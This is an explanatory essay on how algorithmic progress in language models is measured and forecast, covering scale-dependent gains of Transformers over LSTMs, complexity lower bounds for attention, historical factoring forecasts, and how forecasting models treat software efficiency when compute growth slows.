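Suppose a developer adopts the modern Transformer in year 0 and never improves it. Its training compute starts at 10^18 FLOP and grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. The fitted lines then give these gains, starting from the compute that the Transformer uses:

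| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the year-0 Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 91 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 270 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 810 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 2,400 | 1 |

Algorithms seem to improve by 73% every year when measured against the LSTM, even though no new algorithm has been invented since year 0. The smooth trend comes entirely from growth in compute.

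A statistical fit that includes compute can avoid some or all of this error, depending on its slope. If the fit applies the LSTM's slope of 0.067 to every model, it still estimates the full 73% a year. With a slope of 0.08, between the two lines, the estimate is 26% a year. The fit correctly shows no progress after year 0 only with the Transformer's slope of 0.093.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether progress had sped up at some point. The rates before and after the start of 2017 differed sharply, while splitting the data at other years made much less difference. We would expect this if the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, had a steeper slope, or if researchers had begun to invent things faster. Ho and colleagues don't regard the result as strong evidence of a speed-up.

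### Progress compared with what?

Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. The measured gain grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when the baseline is a dense Transformer.

The exact rate against LSTMs depends on which model's compute we start from. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the rounded fits give 48% if we start from the LSTM's compute and 73% if we start from the Transformer's. The rate of zero against dense Transformers assumes that the advantage of mixtures of experts doesn't grow with compute. If it grows slowly, as Krajewski and colleagues' estimates imply, the rate is about 9% a year.

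Both comparisons can be correct because they measure different things. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much more compute we would need if nobody had improved on the LSTM, an amount that can keep growing as long as training runs do. The comparison with dense Transformers shows how much compute a developer who already uses them could save by switching. Someone who wants to know whether researchers are still finding better methods should use a recent method as the reference, because a high rate of progress against an old one is not evidence that they are.

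### When better methods get different budgets

Another problem with estimates from published models is that developers choose how much compute to use. Parker Whitfill discusses this in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* (2025). According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the note, correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency may reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

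Suppose two teams publish models in the same year, and one uses a method that is twice as efficient and four times as much compute. Its model will be as good as the other team's would have been with eight times the compute. A statistician who doesn't know about the better method will credit the whole improvement to the fourfold difference in compute, and so overestimate the effect of compute. If the team with the better method instead uses a quarter of the other team's compute, the statistician will underestimate that effect.

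These errors can bias the estimate of progress in either direction. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year while compute grows 4.1-fold, and the two teams are typical. If better methods get more compute, perhaps because they did well in small tests, the statistician will estimate that algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year. If better methods get less compute, perhaps because teams use them to reach the same quality with fewer resources, the estimate will be 37-fold. To correct the bias, we would need to know how developers set their compute budgets.

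If Whitfill's factor of ten applies to the total of 22,000, about 2,200 remains. That is below the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed from their experiments, so there might be no progress left to explain. The annual rate would fall much less, from about 2.8-fold to 2.2-fold.

### Combining many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia articles is also a narrow measure of what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model scores about 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

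They then assumed that capability is k·log F + b, where F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each generation share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.30 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

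The uncertainty is again large, with estimates from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction each year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was 0.20 for Llama 2 but 0.12 for Llama 3.1. With the Llama 3.1 value, the estimate rises to 20-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why k is so different for this generation and are suspicious of the result.

They describe a version in which algorithms improve k instead of b, so that the gain grows with compute, but they had too little data to estimate it. An estimate would require leading models at very different compute levels. A rise of 0.02 in k would add about 0.18 more capability at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, which is more than half a year of the measured progress in b. But the estimates of k differ by 0.08, so a change of 0.02 would be undetectable.

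### Catching up and moving ahead

We can partly avoid the effect of growing compute by keeping the level of performance fixed. For the developer who never improves the Transformer, the compute needed to match a given LSTM falls once, in year 0, and then stays the same however large the later models are. If the compute needed for an old result keeps falling, something else must be improving too.

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance does seem to have kept falling. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute later models needed to match earlier Transformers halved about every 15 months for Megatron-LM, 6 months for GPT-2 and 7 months for Gopher. They don't rely on these figures, because few models qualify and the rate depends heavily on the chosen level. Still, a single change of slope in 2017 can't explain a continuing fall at a fixed level.

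Estimates of this kind measure how fast developers catch up with an old capability, and the rates can be very high. Ho, Denain and colleagues grouped models into narrow bands of capability and found that the compute required to reach a given band fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. A rate of 60-fold a year is well within that range.

A 60-fold yearly gain from algorithms is harder to believe for the best models. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year while compute grew 4.1-fold, capability would rise by about 0.93 a year at the average value of k. The measured rise among leading models was 0.55 (interval 0.45 to 0.67). Sixfold progress would give 0.54, which matches almost exactly, partly because the sixfold estimate comes from the same data. Sixty-fold progress would fit only if k were about 0.12 or less, as it was for Llama 3.1.

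Catching up should be faster, partly because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation, but only after someone has built the stronger model. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models known to be distilled, although companies often don't say which ones are. Including them lowered the central estimate only slightly, from sixfold to about fivefold.

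Short intervals can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If we treated that as a month of progress in algorithms, the annual gain would be a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. But the models came from two companies with different methods and budgets, so the difference in compute doesn't measure a month of progress.

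### How much of it is better data?

Better training data could explain why the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance keeps falling, even without any new architecture. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) argues for this explanation. The estimates from published models can't be used to test it. Ho and colleagues say their method doesn't distinguish between better data and better use of the same data, so the 8.4-month halving time includes both.

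Direct comparisons of datasets suggest that data played a smaller role, at least up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The study claims a tenfold gain for its own, newer dataset. On a log scale, a factor of ten is about 23% of a total gain of 22,000, and a factor of three is 11%. Data could still account for most of the factor of 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction leaves unexplained.

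Data can't explain why the LSTM and the Transformer had different slopes, because both trained on the same text. Better data also can't help a model that trains only on the text supplied with a benchmark. But adding worked solutions and code to the training data might raise scores on mathematics or programming tests a lot while hardly changing the loss on Wikipedia articles. Some of the disagreement about data may therefore come from different measures of progress. The gain from better data could also depend on scale, since strict selection became less useful as compute grew in the filtering experiments.

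It is also unclear whether better data should count as an efficiency gain at all. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP on having a large model write training text, and this reduces the compute needed to train a new model from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. The gain is tenfold if we count only the training run, but about 1.7-fold if we also count the compute used to write the text. If ten models share the text, the gain for each is about 6.7-fold. If paid experts write the text instead, a count of FLOP omits their work.

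The choice of measure also affects how large other improvements appear. Gundlach and colleagues mention a way of computing attention that saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so it has no compute-equivalent gain. They also cite an estimate that training models to reason at length improves them as much as increasing pretraining compute about tenfold, but such models cost much more to run.

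A comparison like the one for SAT solvers could separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. Researchers would train models with an old and a new recipe, each on an old and a new dataset, at several compute levels. This would cost far less than training a very large LSTM, because it could show whether data or algorithms matter more at ordinary scales without any training at the largest scale. The difficult part would be choosing a fair test, since a model usually has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data.

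## Can the next complexity gain be foreseen?

Past gains in language models are hard to measure, so they are a weak basis for predicting the next one. Forecasters can also draw on older fields, where people have counted discoveries, proved that some are impossible, and published estimates of the resources needed that later events tested. AI developers can try out candidate methods on small models.

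### Turning a yearly rate into a forecast

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases. In the survey by Sherry and Thompson, a problem whose best algorithm took n² steps had a 0.5% chance each year of getting a linear one. If that chance stays constant, the probability of no linear algorithm in 20 years is 0.995^20, or 90.5%, which leaves about a 10% chance of getting one. The same calculation gives a 27% chance of a move from n³ to n², which had a 1.55% chance each year.

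Forecasters can be more confident about a group of problems than about a single one. With ten independent quadratic problems, the chance that at least one becomes linear within 20 years is about 63%, although the base rate can't be used to predict which one.

Algorithms have not improved at a constant rate. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) reports that 33% of the known algorithm families improved in the 1970s but only 7% in the 2010s. A forecaster who extended the 1970s rate would have expected nearly five times as many families to improve in the 2010s as did. An average rate also combines very different problems. For some, the first algorithm tries every possibility, and researchers find a better one within a few years. A problem whose best algorithm has not improved in fifty years of work is probably harder than average, so it is less likely to see an improvement next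 year.

Textbook algorithms are also a poor match for machine learning. The survey covers only exact methods and their worst cases, whereas a language model gives approximate answers and developers judge it by its average loss. Liu adds that textbook problems are likely to be unusually well studied, which leaves less to discover. A younger field may have more easy discoveries left.

We could instead estimate the rate from machine learning's own history, but it contains very few events. Gundlach and colleagues identified two scale-dependent changes between 2012 and 2023, the Transformer and the revised rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Two in 11 years is about 0.18 a year, which would give a 60% chance of at least one more within five years. However, the 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.02 to 0.66 a year, so the five-year forecast could be anything from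 10% to 96%. Counting mixtures of experts as a third event would raise the central estimate.

### Proofs that rule out a gain

A lower bound can settle whether a further complexity gain is possible, which a base rate leaves uncertain. In sorting, for example, a list of n different items can start in n! orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any method that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

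Any method that sorts 1,024 items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 8,770 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which sorts small parts of the list and then combines them, needs at most 9,217, so no comparison method can improve on its worst case by more than about 5%.

This forecast is certain, but it covers only methods that compare items, because a lower bound applies only to the problem and methods it describes. A program that sorts whole numbers in a limited range can instead count how often each value occurs, which takes a number of steps proportional to n.

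Most textbook algorithms are already at or near their lower bounds. In Liu's data, only four of the 113 families have room to move between the broad classes of exponential, polynomial and slower-than-linear growth. Another 22 have exponential algorithms and matching lower bounds, most of which assume that P ≠ NP. A forecaster who applied an average rate of discovery to all the exponential problems would mostly predict discoveries that theorists think impossible.

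Liu's count may slightly understate the room left for improvement. Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem might have an exact algorithm that takes 2^√n steps. At n = 100, that would reduce 2^100 steps to 2^10. Ruling out such gains requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

The assumption theorists use most is the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). It concerns SAT formulas, which are made of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of its conditions holds. Trying every assignment of true and false to n variables takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods exist when each clause has few conditions, but under SETH their advantage disappears as clauses get longer. For every ε above zero, there is a clause length at which no algorithm solves every such formula in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

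A hypothesis about exponential problems can also rule out gains for quadratic ones. Suppose a formula has 40 variables. We split them into two groups of 20 and list all 2^20 (about a million) assignments for each group. For each assignment, we write a row with one entry per clause, 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. The formula has a solution exactly when some row from the first list and some row from the second have no 1 in the same place.

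Comparing every pair of rows takes 2^40 comparisons, the same as trying every assignment. If someone could find a matching pair among M rows in M^1.5 steps, the search would take only 2^30 steps. The same saving would apply to formulas of every size and clause length, so SETH would be false. Theorists call the search for such a pair the orthogonal vectors problem. If solving another problem in less than quadratic time would also let us find these pairs in less than quadratic time, then that problem has the same quadratic lower bound, assuming SETH is true.

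Such proofs can take decades. A quadratic algorithm for aligning two sequences, such as strands of DNA, was available by 1968, but only in 2015 did two teams prove that a much faster one is impossible if SETH is true. Until then, a forecaster would have had no strong reason to rule one out.

### Does attention have to be quadratic?

Attention is the most relevant case for language models. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) uses the orthogonal vectors problem to show that computing attention for n tokens takes close to n² steps if SETH is true.

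Attention compares two lists of vectors, called queries and keys, and gives each pair a weight that grows exponentially with its similarity score. In the simplest version of the proof, the vectors of the search problem become queries and keys, scaled so that one extra point of similarity multiplies the weight by n². If a query has no match, its n weights add up to at most n times the weight of a pair one point short of a match. A match has at least n² times the weight of such a pair, so it is at least n times larger than that total. A fast method for computing attention would therefore also find matches quickly.

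The proof needs large scores, and Alman and Song (2023) worked out how large in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*. If the entries of the vectors stay well below √(log n), an approximate method runs in nearly linear time with very small errors. If the entries can reach about √(log n), no method whose running time grows as a power of n below 2 can achieve the same kind of accuracy, assuming SETH. Both results apply to vectors whose dimension grows in proportion to log n.

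The threshold lies there because entries of √(log n) allow scores of about log n, and the exponential of log n is n. One token can then have as much weight as all the others combined. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that takes a score of about 6.9. With much smaller scores, no token stands out, and a few simple terms approximate the exponential well. If the weight were 1 + q·k for a query q and key k, a program could add up the keys and values once and reuse the totals for every query. The large scores that let attention pick out a single distant word therefore also make it hard to compute quickly.

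These results did not rule out a fast method with an error of n^(−100), which for 1,000 tokens would be far too small to notice. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap. If the values lie between 0 and 1, a program can always answer 0.5 and never be wrong by more than 0.5. The paper shows that, under SETH, no method whose running time grows as a power of n below 2 can guarantee a smaller error on every input, even at the threshold Alman and Song identified.

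Organising a document's keys before answering questions about it doesn't help either. Haverbeck and colleagues showed that after any polynomial amount of such preparation, a model still couldn't guarantee a useful approximation for each new token in much less than n steps.

The assumptions leave several ways to save compute. A method that makes 1% of the comparisons is still quadratic, but it saves 99% of that work. A method can also be fast on ordinary text even if it fails on inputs built to defeat it. *Support Basis* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues) reports that the small entries Alman and Song's fast method needs rarely occur in practice, and proposes another way to decompose the computation. According to Haverbeck and colleagues, any such method must rely on some structure in the data.

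Developers can also replace attention with something else, but a much faster replacement may be unable to do some tasks that attention can. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) studied the task of finding the most similar, or least similar, pair among n documents. A single attention unit with simple networks before and after it can decide whether any pair passes a chosen threshold. They proved that, under SETH, no model of any design can do so in much less than quadratic time once n is large enough.

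Faster designs may still scale about as well as the Transformer. xLSTM, whose compute grows only linearly with context length, had almost the same slope. Predicting ordinary text may seldom require comparing every pair of passages, in which case failures on that task hardly affect the average loss. The lower bounds are strong evidence against a fast replacement that matches attention on every input, but much weaker evidence against a model that predicts text equally well with less compute.

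### What happened to the forecasts about factoring

Lower bounds give almost no help with factoring, the task of finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. The only lower bound on Liu's list is the time a program needs to read the number. But the security of RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard, so people have made explicit forecasts of how much computation it takes since 1977.

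That year, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* challenged readers to factor a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. It also gave an estimate from Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, that a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. In April 1994, a team that included Arjen Lenstra announced the factors of RSA-129, after about 600 volunteers had lent their computers for eight months.

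People often tell this story as a failure to foresee better algorithms, but that is only partly right. The estimate assumed one multiplication per nanosecond, so it implied about 10^33 steps. The paper on RSA that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in early 1978 gave a much lower cost for factoring a number N, based on an unpublished method by Richard Schroeppel:

exp(√(ln N · ln ln N))

For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 steps, or 19,000 years at the paper's assumed speed of a million steps a second. The 1994 team used the quadratic sieve, a 1981 method whose number of steps follows the same formula. This took about 5,000 years of computing at a million instructions a second, or 1.6 × 10^17 instructions. The match is partly luck, because a step is not the same as an instruction and the formula leaves out smaller terms. Still, a forecaster using the formula in 1978 would have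 needed to predict only the growth in the speed and number of computers.

The formula is sub-exponential, which means that its cost grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of digits but faster than any polynomial. Around 1990, researchers developed the number field sieve, whose cost grows more slowly still:

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

| Size of number | Quadratic sieve (steps) | Number field sieve (steps) | Shor's algorithm (quantum gates) |
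|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 (426 bits) | 6 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^7 |
| 1,024 bits | 4 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^8 |
| 2,048 bits | 1 × 10^44 | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^9 |

The two sieves need almost the same amount of computation at the size of RSA-129, but at 2,048 bits the newer one needs nearly a billion times less. This difference was clear from the formulas, but a test on 129-digit numbers would have shown little sign of it.

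People who choose key sizes use the second formula mainly for ratios, scaling up from a real factorisation. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 core-years, or years of work by one processor core. Under the formula, a 2,048-bit number would take about 2.4 × 10^11 times as much work, which is over 600 trillion core-years. This kind of extrapolation has worked well because no general method for ordinary computers has had a better growth rate since the number field sieve, and it would fail as soon as someone found one.

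### An algorithm that arrived before its machine

Such a method did appear in 1994, when Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, but nobody could build a quantum computer at useful scale. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) cites a design for factoring 2,048-bit numbers with about 6,190 qubits, the quantum version of bits, and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, a basic operation on three qubits. The figures in the table scale the number of gates as n³, so doubling the key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits would multiply the gates by eight, while multiplying the computation needed for the number field sieve by about 800 billion.

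Extrapolating from the sieves would not have predicted Shor's algorithm. Once he had discovered it, mathematicians could calculate without an experiment how its advantage would grow. No quantum computer has yet factored a number near this size.

When Shor's algorithm becomes practical depends on hardware. The design with 6,190 qubits assumes that they make no errors. Real qubits are noisy, so a computer needs many of them to produce one reliable qubit. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million noisy qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to one million by combining and simplifying several newer techniques. This is a 20-fold reduction at a fixed problem size, in addition to Shor's earlier improvement in the growth rate.

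If the estimate kept falling at the same average rate, it would reach 50,000 qubits in 2031. But Gidney sees no way to reduce it by another factor of ten under the same physical assumptions. He still supports withdrawing vulnerable encryption systems between 2030 and 2035, because he doesn't want security to depend on slow progress.

Newer estimates show how much those physical assumptions matter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Pinnacle, a proposed design that would use fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. But each qubit would need connections to ten others, the calculation would take nearly a month, and the error-correcting codes have not been simulated extensively and lack efficient decoders. The hardware is different, so this doesn't refute Gidney's judgement. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with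 a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, simulate a machine built from separate modules of atoms and find that the calculation takes only 16% longer than on a single module.

A single curve through all these numbers would combine gains from better algorithms with gains from assuming more demanding machines. To measure progress in the algorithms, we have to hold the hardware assumptions fixed.

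### Testing candidates on small models

A developer that can recognise a promising method early doesn't need to predict its discovery. It can do this by comparing the slopes of the old and new methods' scaling curves across several small model sizes. If each run uses ten times as much compute as the next smaller one, the largest accounts for about 90% of the total compute, so the smaller runs add little.

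The range of scales tested matters more than the number of scales within it. Suppose a developer compares 100 new methods with the same old one, and none of them really has a better slope. Each measurement of reducible loss has a typical random error of 1%, and the developer calculates each slope from the smallest and largest scales.

| Range of compute | Typical error in one slope | Best false improvement among 100 methods |
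|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 100-fold | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.0015 | 0.004 |

On the shortest ladder, the luckiest method would seem to improve the slope by 0.015, more than half the measured gap between the LSTM and the Transformer. Starting from a slope of 0.093, that would suggest a gain that grows about sevenfold over a millionfold increase in compute, even though there is no gain. Testing more ideas makes this problem worse. The developer should retest the winners with new runs and a longer ladder. Even then, poor tuning can bias a fitted slope.

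The opposite mistake is to reject a method because it does worse at small scale. If the steeper improvement from the first table of gains needed twice as much compute as the old method at 10^16 FLOP, its gain there would be 0.5, but it would catch up at 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP and reach a gain of 50 at 10^24 FLOP. A single test at 10^16 FLOP would make it look worse than the old method. A second test at 10^15 FLOP would give a gain of only 0.28, and comparing the two would show that the method was catching up as compute increased.

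Some algorithms that will be useful on larger computers may already be known. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms and hardware seemed to have improved at similar rates. He suggested that people may already know better algorithms whose overhead is too large for small computers, and switch to them as hardware improves. Another possibility he raised is that faster hardware lets researchers explore more ideas. If the first explanation is right, a list of known methods that perform worse than alternatives at small scale would help forecast future gains.

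Hanson also predicted that gains in serial algorithms, which do one step at a time, would slow because serial hardware had slowed. The share of families that improved fell to 7% in the 2010s, which is consistent with his prediction, since the survey excluded parallel algorithms. But the fall began decades before serial hardware slowed, and many families had no room left to improve, so the evidence for Hanson's explanation is weak.

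Small-scale tests have a mixed record in AI. They contributed to the mistaken 2020 rule for dividing compute, but they also correctly predicted the sevenfold saving of a larger mixture-of-experts model. Researchers can use them to estimate the gain from a known method fairly well when they adjust every setting for scale.

### Can AI search speed up discovery?

AI systems now propose algorithms too, so forecasts based on past rates of discovery might be too low. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models suggest changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones.

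AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do this with 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

Saving one multiplication out of 49 lowers the growth rate because the saving compounds when the method is applied recursively. We can divide a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, use the method on the blocks, and repeat inside each block. The number of multiplications for N × N matrices then grows as N^2.792 instead of Strassen's N^2.807. Matrices with about a million rows allow ten levels of division, which saves 19% of the multiplications. The saving reaches half only for matrices with more than 10^20 rows.

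AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method is a complexity gain over Strassen's method, but not over the best known growth rate of about N^2.37, which impractical successors of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm achieve. AlphaEvolve's method is easy to check by multiplying out its 48 products. Later in 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

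DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve made one of the programs used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. This is a constant-factor gain, and outsiders can't easily check it because it depends on the company's own systems. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaDev, produced faster sorting code in 2023. The company reported gains of up to 70% on very short lists but only about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 items. The lower bound for sorting by comparisons had already ruled out a better growth rate.

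Automatic search favours constant-factor gains because its tests have to finish quickly. A system that tests on small problems may discard a method that would do better only on large ones, just as a developer may discard a design that performs worse at small scale. Matrix multiplication avoids this difficulty because a better method for one small size can be used repeatedly on larger matrices. Few other problems are known to have this structure. For the rest, the test would have to measure how the amount of computation grows over several problem sizes, or the system would have to supply a proof.

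AI may also help with the proofs. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* describes AI agents helping to write a mathematical argument in a form that a computer can check. The algorithm had been known for three decades, so the work shows progress in verification rather than discovery, but faster verification would let researchers consider more candidates.

Researchers could test whether AI has raised the rate of discovery by continuing to count improvements in a fixed list of problems. At the pace of the 2010s, there would be about four improvements across the 113 textbook families in five years. If AI doubled the rate, there would be about eight, but even at the old rate there would be a 5% chance or so of seeing eight or more. A modest acceleration would therefore take years to detect in this list, but a tenfold one would soon be obvious unless too few of the problems can still be improved.

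## What this means for forecasts of AI progress

Anyone who forecasts AI capabilities ten years ahead has to assume something about how algorithms will improve. Most forecasting models represent algorithms by a single number that multiplies compute and grows over time. This works well enough while compute is growing, even if the gains from better methods depend on scale, but it works less well when growth in compute slows or stops.

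### Algorithms as a multiplier

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a new method shifts the curve relating compute to capability sideways by some factor. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), Epoch's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses the same idea. In GATE, software efficiency S is the number of operations in the starting year that one operation today is worth. S starts at 1 and grows at the rate

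θ · I^λ · S^(−φ) · (log S_max − log S) / log S_max

Here I is spending on software research, and θ and λ determine how much progress that spending buys. If φ is positive, improvements get harder to find as S rises. The last factor slows growth as S approaches a ceiling, S_max. If the ceiling were one million, for example, this factor would halve the growth rate by the time S reached 1,000.

Part of the argument for a ceiling is that many standard algorithms have already reached their lower bounds. But we can't infer from a lower bound for sorting how little compute a language model could need, so where the ceiling is remains largely a guess. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older model with a similar limit, the default range came from an internal poll.

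The GATE equation doesn't depend on the size of training runs. With steady research spending and no new hardware, S would keep growing until it neared the ceiling. GATE acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute can't capture improvements whose value varies with scale.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also multiplies training compute by software efficiency, but it represents research in more detail. Progress depends on coding, compute for experiments, and research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). Including experiment compute moved the model's date for a superhuman coder back by about a year. In this model, a shortage of compute slows the discovery of better methods but doesn't reduce the gain from a known method.

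### When compute stops growing

The developer in the earlier example adopts the modern Transformer in year 0 and never improves it. Compute grows 4.1-fold a year from 10^18 FLOP as before, but now stops growing after year 6. A forecaster has measured algorithms against the LSTM and found that they improve by 73% a year. The forecaster extends that trend and predicts the loss by putting effective compute into the LSTM's scaling law.

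| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM, forecast | Gain over the LSTM, actual | Reducible loss, forecast | Reducible loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 91 | 91 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10^19 | 470 | 470 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 7,300 | 2,400 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 22,000 | 2,400 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

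The forecast is right for six years. By year 10 it overstates the gain ninefold, and the developer would need nearly five times as much compute to reach the predicted loss. A comparison with the year-0 Transformer would have revealed the mistake by showing no progress, but more data of the same kind from the first six years wouldn't have.

Developers do adopt new methods, so a real pause would be less extreme. Forethought uses an estimate from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025, while compute grew. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Even 13 months is a misleading guide to the future, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM. According to the fitted lines, that change alone gives about a 91-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP,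 so everything else contributed less than a doubling in eight years.

That remainder is probably too low, because the reconstruction leaves out most improvements in data, and the compute needed to match older Transformers seems to have kept falling. The rate of progress on fixed compute is therefore likely between this near-standstill and the historical trend, which is a very wide range.

### Algorithms that need compute to pay off

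Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a simple alternative in an appendix. The usual model is

capability = S · C

where C is training compute and S is again software efficiency. Their alternative is

capability = min(S, C) · C

where min(S, C) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms raise capability only while S is below C. After that, capability stays at C² until compute grows. The table shows this in arbitrary units.

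| Software efficiency S | Capability when C = 100 | Capability when C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even if S stayed at 1,000, the usual estimate of S (capability divided by compute) would rise from 100 to 1,000 when compute grew tenfold. The gain over the LSTM similarly rose without any new algorithm.

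The alternative is deliberately extreme. On the fitted lines, a Transformer's effective compute, in units of LSTM compute, grows as about C^1.39 rather than C². Cunningham and colleagues also write that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the simple multiplier is wrong. That seems too strong, because the slopes were measured over little more than a tenfold range of compute, but the evidence favours some dependence on scale.

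Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may instead have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have large runs. A developer whose compute is growing has little reason to spend years improving small runs, while one short of compute has no reason to look for methods that help only at large scale, and couldn't test them anyway. Economists call this influence of incentives on which kinds of technology people invent directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find more methods that work well in small runs, and the past would be a poor guide to how many exist.

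### Task length under a compute slowdown

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how time horizons would change if compute grew more slowly.

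They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, S · C, and that software efficiency improves at the rate

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) · X^λ

where X is the compute used for experiments. When β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more experiments. Human and AI researchers don't appear in the equation, so the model rules out by assumption that automated research could speed up progress on fixed hardware.

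Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate proportional to X^λ/S^β. That rate can stay constant only if S^β grows as fast as X^λ, so in the long run S grows λ/β times as fast as X. If the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power γ, and training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same, and about 7.7 times as long if experiment compute also grows tenfold and the algorithms improve accordingly. Better algorithms account for almost half of the horizon's growth on a log scale, but algorithmic progress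 slows when compute growth slows.

The projection uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, in which growth in compute slows after about 2028. In this projection, a model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are greater for longer horizons and higher reliability because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown.

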